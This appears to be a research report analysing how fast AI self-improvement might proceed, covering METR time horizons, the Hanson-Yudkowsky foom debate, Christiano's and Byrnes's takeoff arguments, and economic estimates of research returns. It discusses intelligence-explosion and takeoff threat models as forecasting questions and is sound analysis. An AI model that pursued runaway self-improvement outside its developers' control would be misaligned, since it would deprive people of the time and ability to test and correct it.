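The best-known graph of AI progress plots METR's 50% limit on task length, which METR calls the time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that becomes vertical at a finite date. METR finds each model's horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple version of that curve, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

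1 / (1 + *t*/*h*),

where *h* is the horizon. With a horizon of 16 hours, a model completes an eight-hour task about 67% of the time. If the horizon rises to 160 hours, the figure becomes 95%, and at 1,600 hours it is 99.5%. A hundredfold rise on the graph thus corresponds to going from two successes in three to nearly complete reliability on a day's work.

In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says there is a good argument that the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially, since AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite horizon. Ord accepts that the horizon could become infinite but thinks this would mean much less than it seems to, because a system perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses might still be unable to learn continually or think creatively. METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the work a company can automate.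 A model might need help half as often, but with harder problems each time.

Equal distances on the graph may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with a fairly small improvement, so an apparent leap in this lower range is weak evidence of a leap in ability. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, would take a much larger improvement.

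The measured rate of progress also depends on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its task collection, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises growth from about 4.6-fold a year to about 6.9-fold. But when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human completion times, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Individual horizons were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

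The graph is therefore better at showing a trend over years than at showing whether one new model broke from it. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, so a model with twice that horizon might not be a surprise. The newest models are near or past the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks, where the graph is least reliable and could miss a real break in the trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

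### Gradual, sudden and jump

In the rest of this report, "gradual" and "sudden" describe how AI systems' ability to do AI research grows, as people inside the developer would see it. A takeoff is gradual if there are systems of intermediate ability and the developer has months to use and test them before far more capable ones replace them. It is sudden if the developer doesn't get that time, either because one improvement skips the intermediate levels or because the whole takeoff takes weeks or less. "Jump" refers only to the first case.

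By these definitions, the thirty-day climb is sudden but contains no jump. The model that gets 10% better each month improves gradually, even though its yearly release surprises the public. A system that updates daily can be either gradual or sudden, depending on how much it changes in a few months. A gradual takeoff can accelerate, and it can leave one company far ahead.

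## Whether continual learning would set off a sudden jump

If someone found a method that let AI systems learn on the job without forgetting, the first system to use it might be only somewhat better than its predecessors, or it might skip the intermediate levels of research ability. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated jumps of this kind in late 2008, in the blog posts that make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI system going very quickly from unimpressive to overwhelmingly capable.

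### Yudkowsky's keyhole

Yudkowsky claimed that a self-improving AI system would almost certainly either stall or explode. He compared self-improvement to owning a bond that pays $10 of interest a year. The total received grows linearly if the owner spends the interest, but exponentially if the owner buys more bonds with it, because each payment then increases later ones. Evolution improved brains, but better brains didn't make evolution better at designing them. Human brains then produced science and technology, which left the brains much as they were. A system that redesigned its own way of thinking would improve its ability to make further improvements.

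This doesn't guarantee a takeoff, and Yudkowsky gave examples of loops that stop early. A programmer can run an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, on its own code, but the compiler speeds up only once, by perhaps 50%. EURISKO, an early AI program that modified its own rules of thumb, made some useful changes and then ran out of them. But he thought that such a strong loop with so many steps should "either flatline or blow up". He considered steady progress at a pace people could follow very unlikely, because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

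His model for this was a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 new ones, the reaction shrinks to about a four-hundredth of its original size after 10,000 generations. At 1.0006, it grows to about 400 times its original size in the same number of generations.

The example shows how little separates growth from decline, but the growth is fast only because neutron generations are extremely short. If each round of AI improvement took three months, a quantity growing by a factor of 1.0006 per round would take about 290 years to double. An AI explosion requires a factor well above 1 or very short rounds, and the keyhole argument doesn't show that AI development would have either.

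Readers of *Hard Takeoff*, one of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, raised a similar objection. One pointed out that the growth rate in his equation could take any value, so no special line separated slow from fast. Yudkowsky had already answered that the narrow range he meant was the human timescale. Later in the debate he noted that a processor running at 2 gigahertz performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century. That range is quite narrow compared with all the speeds a machine might have.

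This argument would be persuasive if the speed of self-improvement were drawn at random from every possible speed. But another reader, Phil Goetz, replied that people would do the early work on AI, and that even after that the system would depend on the human economy for parts. Modern AI research also involves training runs that take months. So it would be no coincidence if the process started at a human pace. The reply is weaker for later stages, when AI might have removed some of these delays.

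Yudkowsky also described a jump that requires no self-improvement. Suppose a system needs fifty years to carry out the improvements it has planned, and then gains 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times faster, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement runs on the larger hardware. He called such unused resources an overhang. Today's leading models already run in some of the largest data centres in the world, so they don't have 10,000 times as much computing power left to acquire, but a system that needed very little hardware would.

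### Hanson's many small innovations

Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that a hypothetical company, UberTool, could use its tools to improve one another until it took over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who planned in the early 1960s to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart foresaw where computing was heading years before almost anyone else, but the tools didn't make his team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

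Yudkowsky considered Engelbart's loop too weak to be a fair test, because a mouse doesn't improve the engineer's brain. This is reasonable, since an AI doing research would do the thinking itself, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point about where improvements come from. Hanson added that economies contain dozens of factors that speed one another up, usually producing ordinary exponential growth, with rare shifts to a faster rate. A model that includes two such factors and leaves out everything that slows them down can easily produce explosive growth.

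Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed less about speed than it first appeared. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to be claiming that one system's capability would grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that people might need years to bring a system to the critical point. From there he expected two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before the system had advanced nanotechnology, and he said that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson replied that if others could see it happening after one year, they would have another year to stop it.

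Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest. He expected AI to improve mainly by accumulating content that developers could share, such as knowledge and well-chosen habits of attention. Yudkowsky expected the gains to come mainly from a few deep insights into a system's architecture. He also thought AI designs would differ too much for improvements to transfer easily between them.

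Hanson and Yudkowsky were both wrong about some things. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, but pretraining has made a lot of progress with a fairly similar method. He was right, though, that AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", because the data is mostly human writing. The leading developers also use variants of the same network design and borrow one another's methods, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to what Yudkowsky did.

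Yudkowsky said in advance that it would count against him "to some degree" if programmers pushed a system fairly smoothly up to average human ability while it contributed little to its own design. He thought this unlikely, but language models have developed much like this. He was more definite that programmers couldn't push such a system beyond the smartest humans and have it keep improving smoothly, without an intelligence explosion. Nobody can check that yet, because no system can do all of AI research.

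### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a small change in design can have enormous effects is the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, and their ancestors separated only a few million years ago. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet only humans have built computers and rockets. There is no sign that evolution ran into steeply diminishing returns. Yudkowsky guesses in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that one improvement led to another. For example, getting better at modelling other individuals may have helped our ancestors model themselves.

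He called this only a light suggestion that general intelligence has a threshold, since many separate adaptations can evolve in a few million years. Paul Christiano made a stronger objection in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). Evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill with technology, so they are probably much worse at it than an animal with a brain of that size could be. When selection began to favour such skills, progress looked sudden because easy improvements were still available. AI developers, by contrast, constantly test their systems for useful abilities and keep whatever improves them, so they should find the easy improvements early.

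Yudkowsky returned to the comparison in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his 2013 report on how much a system gains by reinvesting its improvements in further thinking. His outline of it, *New report*, includes the problem of how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from greater individual intelligence, and how much from a one-time gain when our ancestors became able to accumulate knowledge over generations.

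If accumulation explains most of the gap, an AI system that suddenly became able to build on its own experience might make a similar jump. But language models already have a large part of this gain, because pretraining gives them much of what people have written down over thousands of years. They still lack a good way to add to it themselves. The human jump also took many thousands of years, so it was sudden only by the standards of evolution.

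### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

Hanson expected the first human-level AI systems to be copies of human brains running on computers, which looks less likely now than it did in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is partly why Christiano took over arguing for gradual change, reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding his own.

Christiano's central argument is that before anyone builds a machine that does something very well, someone has usually built one that does it slightly worse. If AI that can do research is worth billions of dollars, AI that can do half as much is worth a lot too. Companies will build it as soon as they can and use it to make the next one. A jump would mean every company had overlooked something very valuable that was within reach.

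When Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed this in 2021, they disagreed largely about how often sudden jumps happen. Yudkowsky thought that researchers and investors miss important things all the time, and that some technologies do little until they cross a threshold, just as a pile of uranium can't sustain a chain reaction until it reaches criticality. Christiano accepted that jumps occur but expected them mostly where few people were trying, and by then many people were trying to improve AI.

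Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding near-term events that they would clearly predict differently. Economic growth was one candidate, since Christiano expected it to become very rapid before the most powerful systems arrived and Yudkowsky didn't. The world economy is growing far too slowly to double in four years, although AI already writes most of the code at leading AI companies. That fits Yudkowsky's view slightly better, but Christiano's forecast was about the last few years before a takeoff, and those years may not have begun.

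The other candidate was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of being able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. AI reached that standard in 2025. Because Yudkowsky had thought the result about twice as likely, someone who had considered their views equally plausible should now favour his by about two to one. Christiano had said that losing might raise his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%.

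Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but the way AI reached gold fits his argument rather well, because a slightly worse version came first. The year before, Google DeepMind's systems had won the equivalent of a silver medal, one point short of gold.

### Byrnes's brain in a basement

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a simple way to separate the possible causes of a fast takeoff:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

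Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a company doubles its effort while improvements become 50% harder to find, progress speeds up by a third. If a discovery makes improvements ten times easier to find, the same staff make progress ten times as fast.

Bostrom gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low near the human level. For instance, a machine that had just learned to read with real understanding could quickly absorb the contents of the world's libraries. Language models instead absorbed much of that material while they were still far worse than people at most jobs, and the benefits arrived over several generations of models. We can't use Bostrom's formula to predict whether the benefits of continual learning will also arrive gradually unless we specify how optimization power and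 recalcitrance will change, and nobody has a good way to measure recalcitrance.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, progress is fast because AI systems supply ever more optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving AI. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, instead expects a collapse in recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving AI (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025). He thinks that language models will never become superintelligent, and that someone will eventually discover a different kind of AI that learns continually from its own experience, much like a brain.

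His evidence that such a design exists is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. Its roughly 100 million similar units learn to see, speak, do mathematics and run companies without a separate design for each. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, so he thinks the core of the design must be fairly simple. Children who grow up without hearing or seeing a grammatical language can invent one together, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, but a language model trained on no grammatical text would not invent one.

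Byrnes guesses that a human-level system of this kind could train on roughly one consumer graphics card, and that with more hardware a run might take a couple of weeks. He expects no more than 30 person-years of research between the point where the approach first looks relevant and superintelligence, compared with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*. That would take between zero and two years, with zero possible because a single training run might pass both points. The system would become good at AI research along with everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten the last part of an already very fast takeoff.

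The lack of warning follows from how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates people, but Byrnes thinks imitation also limits how far it can go. A system that has to work things out for itself would look unimpressive for most of its development, and nobody would pay much attention until it could do something language models couldn't. By then, he argues, most of the hard work would be over. He compares this pattern to the development of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Building a program that could teach itself to play as well as a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than one took very little more.

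Christiano's argument suggests that if such a powerful design were available, someone would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs are rare when there is a lot of money to be made. But he points out that nobody put wheels on suitcases for a long time, and that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, was still unproved when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize. The suitcase example is weak because few people were trying to improve suitcases. The Riemann hypothesis is a better example because mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 150 years, though without the billions of dollars that companies have put into AI.

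Byrnes had predicted that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like search engines. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from February 2026, he supposed that how capable they had become would have surprised him. He also stopped saying that they would "plateau", since even chess programs keep improving at chess. But he still expected them to struggle in areas that no human had explored. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* mentions a growing number of reports that models help with cutting-edge research in mathematics and physics, which is some evidence against this. If language models also help to discover Byrnes's new kind of AI, it will be connected to the gradual process he wants to separate it from.

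His best argument is that anyone who expects a smooth takeoff has to name a bottleneck that lets the new kind of AI do impressive things but keeps it from becoming superintelligent for years. The bottleneck can't be the number of copies, their speed or their size, because developers could increase all of these quickly.

One possible answer is that the first version of the design would work badly. Mice, monkeys and chimpanzees have cortexes built on much the same plan as ours, so that plan can also produce much less intelligence. Byrnes could reply that an engineer might get from mouse-level to human-level intelligence within weeks by adding computing power, which would be true if size were the main difference. But Yudkowsky himself thinks better design contributed more than size to human intelligence. Design improvements have to come from research, which could easily take more than 30 person-years.

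### The overhang

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that continual learning could produce "a step change in general capability" if the lack of it is the main thing holding AI back. The argument starts from the fact that language models already know more than any person. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the leading models score over 90%, while experts with doctorates score about 70% in their own fields. If somebody found a working method of continual learning, a developer could add it to existing models, run them on chips it already owned, and make as many copies as the chips allowed.

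A reader's comment on the essay suggests that the overhang could be larger than it looks. Models train mostly on finished documents, which rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and gradually improving. Titans, the Google design whose memory network changes its own weights, might already be capable of crude continual learning, and nobody would know because nobody has trained it on examples of that process. If so, what is missing is data. But a company would have to spend a lot to collect it, and would probably see the model improve with each batch.

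OpenAI's o1 and o3, the 2024 models that learned to reason at length before answering, are a partial precedent for a large gain from a new training method. Greenblatt and Mallen of Redwood Research cite them as an example in arguing that a major algorithmic advance could open up a period of fast progress with many easy improvements, even without a feedback loop. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also predicts that continual learning will resemble that advance. It reports that the time horizon of AI systems doubled about every seven months over six years, but every four to five months from 2024, a change from about 3.3-fold to roughly sixfold growth a year. This was a major acceleration, but the models still passed through the intermediate horizons.

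Partial forms of continual learning make a sudden jump less likely because they provide some of the gain early. Agents already keep notes and compress their own histories, and developers train new models on records of earlier work. Suppose agents with good notes can finish 70% of week-long research projects, and agents that update their weights can finish 75%. People outside the company would then hardly notice the new method. If agents with notes could finish only 20%, the change would be a jump. The size of the gap depends on how well the partial methods work when the new one arrives, and they are improving.

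Closing a small gap in AI's abilities could still speed up research a lot if it were the last gap. If AI does 90% of the research work almost instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research is at most ten times as fast as before. If continual learning let AI do that last 10% too, this limit would disappear. This seems a better argument for a jump than the size of the overhang, because it applies even if notes are nearly good enough. But it holds only if continual learning would let AI take over all the remaining human tasks at once. It seems more likely that AI would take them over one by one as it learned each.

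Even an excellent learner needs something to learn from. An agent that could learn to repair training runs as efficiently as a person would still be a beginner on its first day. When the developer switched on continual learning, the agent's ability would start to rise faster rather than jump. Many copies working in parallel could make the rise very steep, at least where there were enough failed runs to study.

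Byrnes doubts that language models can learn indefinitely in this way. A reader of his interview imagined a million copies of a future model, Opus 9, each gathering a week's experience that would help train Opus 10, and compared this to human generations passing on what they know. Byrnes replied that the model would make mistakes, train on them, become more confident in them, and eventually get worse.

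Mathematically, a model is already the best possible predictor of its own output, so training it on a very large, unfiltered sample of that output would leave it unchanged. It can improve only if something else, such as an experiment, a test or a person, separates the good answers from the bad. Another reader argued that this favours the model, since agents doing real research would be running experiments all the time. But the pace of learning would still depend on the pace of reliable feedback, which a better learning method doesn't necessarily increase.

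For language models, a working method of continual learning seems more likely to speed up progress than to make it skip levels. A jump is more plausible if Byrnes is right that a different kind of AI will replace language models, because improvements to notes and retraining would then have already delivered much less of the gain from continual learning.

### Crossing a threshold without a jump

All of this leaves open whether self-improvement has a critical point, as Yudkowsky's comparison with uranium suggests, and what people would see if AI development passed it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a mathematical answer. Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, defines a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for diseases:

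*R* = χ·*a* / σ.

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later AI research, if nothing gets in the way. χ is the share of that effect that survives testing and training and reaches the next system. σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If *a* is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then *R* is 0.75, and the effect of any single improvement fades over successive rounds. If χ rises to 0.8, *R* becomes 1.2 and the effect grows. Continual learning could raise χ by letting more of what one system learns reach the next. It could also shorten the delay before an improvement starts to help.

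The pace of progress doesn't jump when *R* passes 1, although the system's long-run behaviour changes completely. In the simplest case, each round multiplies a small lead by *R*. After ten rounds, a lead of 1% becomes about 0.90% if *R* is 0.99 and about 1.10% if *R* is 1.01, a difference too small to measure with any benchmark. The delay before an improvement feeds back into research also limits the pace. If *R* is 1.1 and the delay is half a year, a lead takes at least 3.6 years to double, however many researchers and chips the company adds.

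Burtsev also simulated whole takeoffs with different strengths of feedback. Progress gets harder as the system approaches the limit of what its basic approach can achieve. He placed human-level AI halfway to that limit and superintelligence 80% of the way there. The peak values of *R* below follow from his formula:

| Feedback strength (*a*) | Peak *R* | Years to human-level AI | Years from there to superintelligence |
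|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

When *a* is 3, *R* rises slightly above 1 and falls back below it well before AI reaches the human level. Nothing in that period looks like a takeoff, though it leaves AI permanently further ahead. When *a* is 15, *R* starts at 3.75, but AI takes four and a half years to reach the human level and then only about five months to reach superintelligence. *R* can therefore be above 1 for years before progress becomes visibly rapid.

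Burtsev chose the values of *a* to produce different patterns and set the baseline pace, without feedback, so that human-level AI would arrive in 2050, so the years in the table aren't forecasts. But the simulations weaken the keyhole argument. Feedback strengths from 0.5 to 15, a thirtyfold range, give transitions lasting from about five months to five decades, all within the human timescale that Yudkowsky thought AI would almost certainly miss. This is partly because *R* falls as progress gets harder, so nothing has to hold it at exactly the right value, and partly because the model starts from a human pace of research, as Goetz said it should.

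The model also supports Hanson's point, which has become more important since 2008, that a takeoff could begin across an industry without beginning inside any one company. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own, and each passes improvements to the other with a strength of 0.5. Neither could sustain a takeoff alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. A company that measured only its own loop would miss the takeoff.

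Burtsev recommends measuring whether each gain in AI's research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next one. A fast rise in benchmark scores isn't enough to show this, because a company can also get one by hiring more people and buying more chips.

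## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier: returns to research effort

Burtsev's reproduction number depends on how much an improvement helps later research and on how much harder later research has become. Economists have long used a model of research that includes both effects, and several groups have tried to estimate its parameters from the history of AI.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, introduces the idea with a toy example. One AI system, running on a fixed set of chips, does all the research and writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough advances to run twice as many copies of the system on the same chips, so the first doubling takes two months.

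Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two copies need three months to write the six, and four copies need four and a half months to write the 18. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, so progress slows. Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers, and that each later doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, and the third takes about five weeks. If this went on, the number of copies would exceed any finite number within eight months.

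Improvements get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up in the second because the workforce doubles each time, while the work needed for the next doubling grows by only 50%. Progress can therefore speed up even as improvements get harder to find, as long as the difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce.

### The model in symbols

Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software and *E* for the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use the standard equation

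*dA/dt* = *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ,

where *dA/dt* is the speed at which software quality rises. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate = *E*^λ / *A*^β.

The number λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. Doubling the labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If λ is 1, progress is twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it is only 41% faster, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The number β measures how quickly good ideas run out. Each doubling of software quality divides the growth rate by 2^β, unless more researchers make up for it.

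When people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies hire. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping progress at the same rate has taken far more researchers over the years.

Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also enlarges the workforce, because the same chips can run more copies. Labour is then proportional to software quality, or *E* = *kA*, and the equation becomes

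growth rate = *c* · *A*^(λ−β),

where *k* and *c* are constants. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, and if the two are equal, it stays the same.

The returns to research effort, *r*, are the ratio λ/β, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. *r* is also the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. In the toy example, *r* is about 0.6 in the version that fades and 1.7 in the version that takes off. In this model, Burtsev's reproduction number equals *r* if the full effect of each improvement reaches the next system.

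Ord uses *r* for a different number, 1 + λ − β. Like the ratio, it is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but the two values can differ a lot. Ord's number determines how sharply progress accelerates, which the ratio alone does not. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 2, Ord's number is 1.4, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the ratio is still 2, but Ord's number is 1.1 and each doubling takes 93% as long as the last. From here on, *r* means the ratio.

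The step from *A* to *E* is easy to defend for gains in efficiency but harder for gains in intelligence, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more intelligent one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that gains in capability also add proportionally to the workforce, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Ord points out that a model built on efficiency describes a labour explosion, in which AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He thinks such a model may still be useful as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent and would presumably do so when that brought larger gains.

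### From 4.5 months to two weeks

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the computation needed to train a model of a given ability.

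Software quality has to double about 8.5 times for the pace of progress to rise tenfold. Nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time AI advances as much in about five weeks as it now does in a year.

The result depends heavily on λ. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that λ is 0.8 and β is still 1.01. Each doubling then takes about 16% longer than the last:

| Doubling | Months if λ is 1.40 | Months if λ is 0.80 |
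|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 10.8 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| All nine | 17 | 78 |

In both columns, the software ends up 512 times as good as it was at the start, but in the second this takes six and a half years.

If the pattern in the first column continued, the doublings would become so short that software quality would pass every finite level about 19 months after the start. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects this kind of growth, called singular growth, to happen literally. Real software has some limit, and *r* has to fall below 1 before progress reaches it. The model could still describe a long stretch of progress before then, just as exponential growth describes a population well until food runs short.

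The example is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace, as if replacing the human researchers made no immediate difference. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher a day. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems needed no more computing power than today's. If these systems immediately made software progress eight times as fast, all nine doublings would take about two months.

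### What a λ above 1 suggests about the data

A λ of 1.40 is strange because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and Ord includes this limit in his statement of the model.

A λ above 1 isn't impossible, since a larger field might benefit from specialisation. But more likely, something else grew along with the number of researchers, most obviously computing power, and the analysis credited the researchers with its effects. If twice as many researchers also had several times as many chips, the progress due to the chips would look like a benefit of having more researchers.

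λ and β are also hard to estimate separately. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when software and research effort both grow at steady rates, the ratio of the two growth rates gives *r*. Steady growth therefore provides good evidence about *r*, the ratio of λ to β, but very little about either value individually. Halving both of Chan and colleagues' values, to λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505, leaves *r* at 1.39 and brings λ back into the usual range. Each doubling then takes 87% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast after about 32 months.

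So if the ratio is right, the odd value of λ casts doubt on the 17-month figure but not on the conclusion that progress would accelerate. However, if growing computing power inflated λ, it probably inflated the ratio too.

### Where the estimates come from

Chan and colleagues took their values from estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published with the research organisation Epoch AI in 2025. The central estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest.

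The estimates of *r* are very uncertain. For language models, Ho and Whitfill's analysis gave a 90% probability that *r* lies between 1.07 and 3.21. The corresponding ranges for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. Only the range for language models, the most relevant field, lies entirely above 1. However, these ranges cover only the uncertainty within the analysis, and Ho and Whitfill stress that the data behind it is poor.

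The estimates of *r* use publication records in each field to measure research labour, so they leave out help from other fields. The Transformer, for instance, relies on shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers, an idea that came largely from computer vision. Publication records also leave out engineers who train models but never write papers. These omissions can make the estimate of *r* too high or too low. If the number of people left out grew more slowly than the number counted, total research effort grew more slowly than estimated, and the true *r* is higher.

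To measure output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume steady progress. They suspect that progress wasn't steady, because reasoning models may have sped it up.

A second method, used as a check, relies on data from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Total research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year if computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the cost. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of software growth by the logarithm of input growth (1.10/1.15) gives an *r* of about 0.96. The two methods therefore give estimates on opposite sides of the threshold.

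The 0.96 estimate still includes growth in computing power as part of research effort. If the number of chips stopped growing and only AI labour increased, with the same weights, every estimate would fall to about a third of its value. Even the 1.9 for language models would become 0.63. Whether computing power limits research that much is disputed, but an *r* measured while the number of chips was growing can't be assumed to hold once that growth stops.

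Growing computing power can also distort measurements of progress. Chan and colleagues note that the Transformer improved large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that improvements to pretraining cut the computation needed each year by a factor of about 1.5 at small scale and 2.5 at the largest scale. If researchers with a fixed stock of chips could manage only the slower rate, *r* would be less than half as large.

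The estimates could also be too low. Most cover only pretraining and leave out improvements in post-training and scaffolds. And if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one, a more capable AI system adds more to the workforce than the model accounts for.

A more basic worry is that economists tested the model on research effort that grew by a few per cent a year, but people now apply it to a workforce that might grow a thousandfold within a few years. The equation has no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and every experiment takes time to run.

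### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that more statistical analysis of the same records would add little, so they propose experiments. One would retrain models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, to measure how much "software progress" comes from better data. If most of it does, they would think an explosion less likely, because AI systems may not be able to improve data as quickly as code.

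Another experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. This would address the confounding directly, since labour would stay the same while computing power varied. A third would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could learn a lot from small experiments. But a convincing test needs a training run at the largest scale, which very few organisations can afford.

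Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions. A company could vary the amount of AI labour it gives different teams, which is much easier than hiring and moving people. An even cheaper option is to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Their answers would be rough, but so are the published estimates, and managers have seen what happens when a team runs short of chips.

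### How Forethought arrives at 1.2

Eth and Davidson reached a similar range by a different method. Their main evidence is an earlier Epoch AI study of image recognition. The computation needed to train an image-recognition system halved every nine months, and each doubling of research effort brought about 1.4 doublings of efficiency, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The same method gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a way of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

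These fields are only loosely related to building language models, so their spread is useful mainly as a reason not to treat 1.4 as a fixed value.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted for post-training and gains in capability, which the studies left out, and guessed that *r* is now between 1 and 4. They lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 when they held hardware constant. The geometric midpoint of that range is 1. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely", which seems a fair reading, but the range would support the opposite conclusion about equally well.

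Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, sets out the adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Post-training and scaffolds bring further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
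| Researchers have no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Earlier research uses up some of the improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

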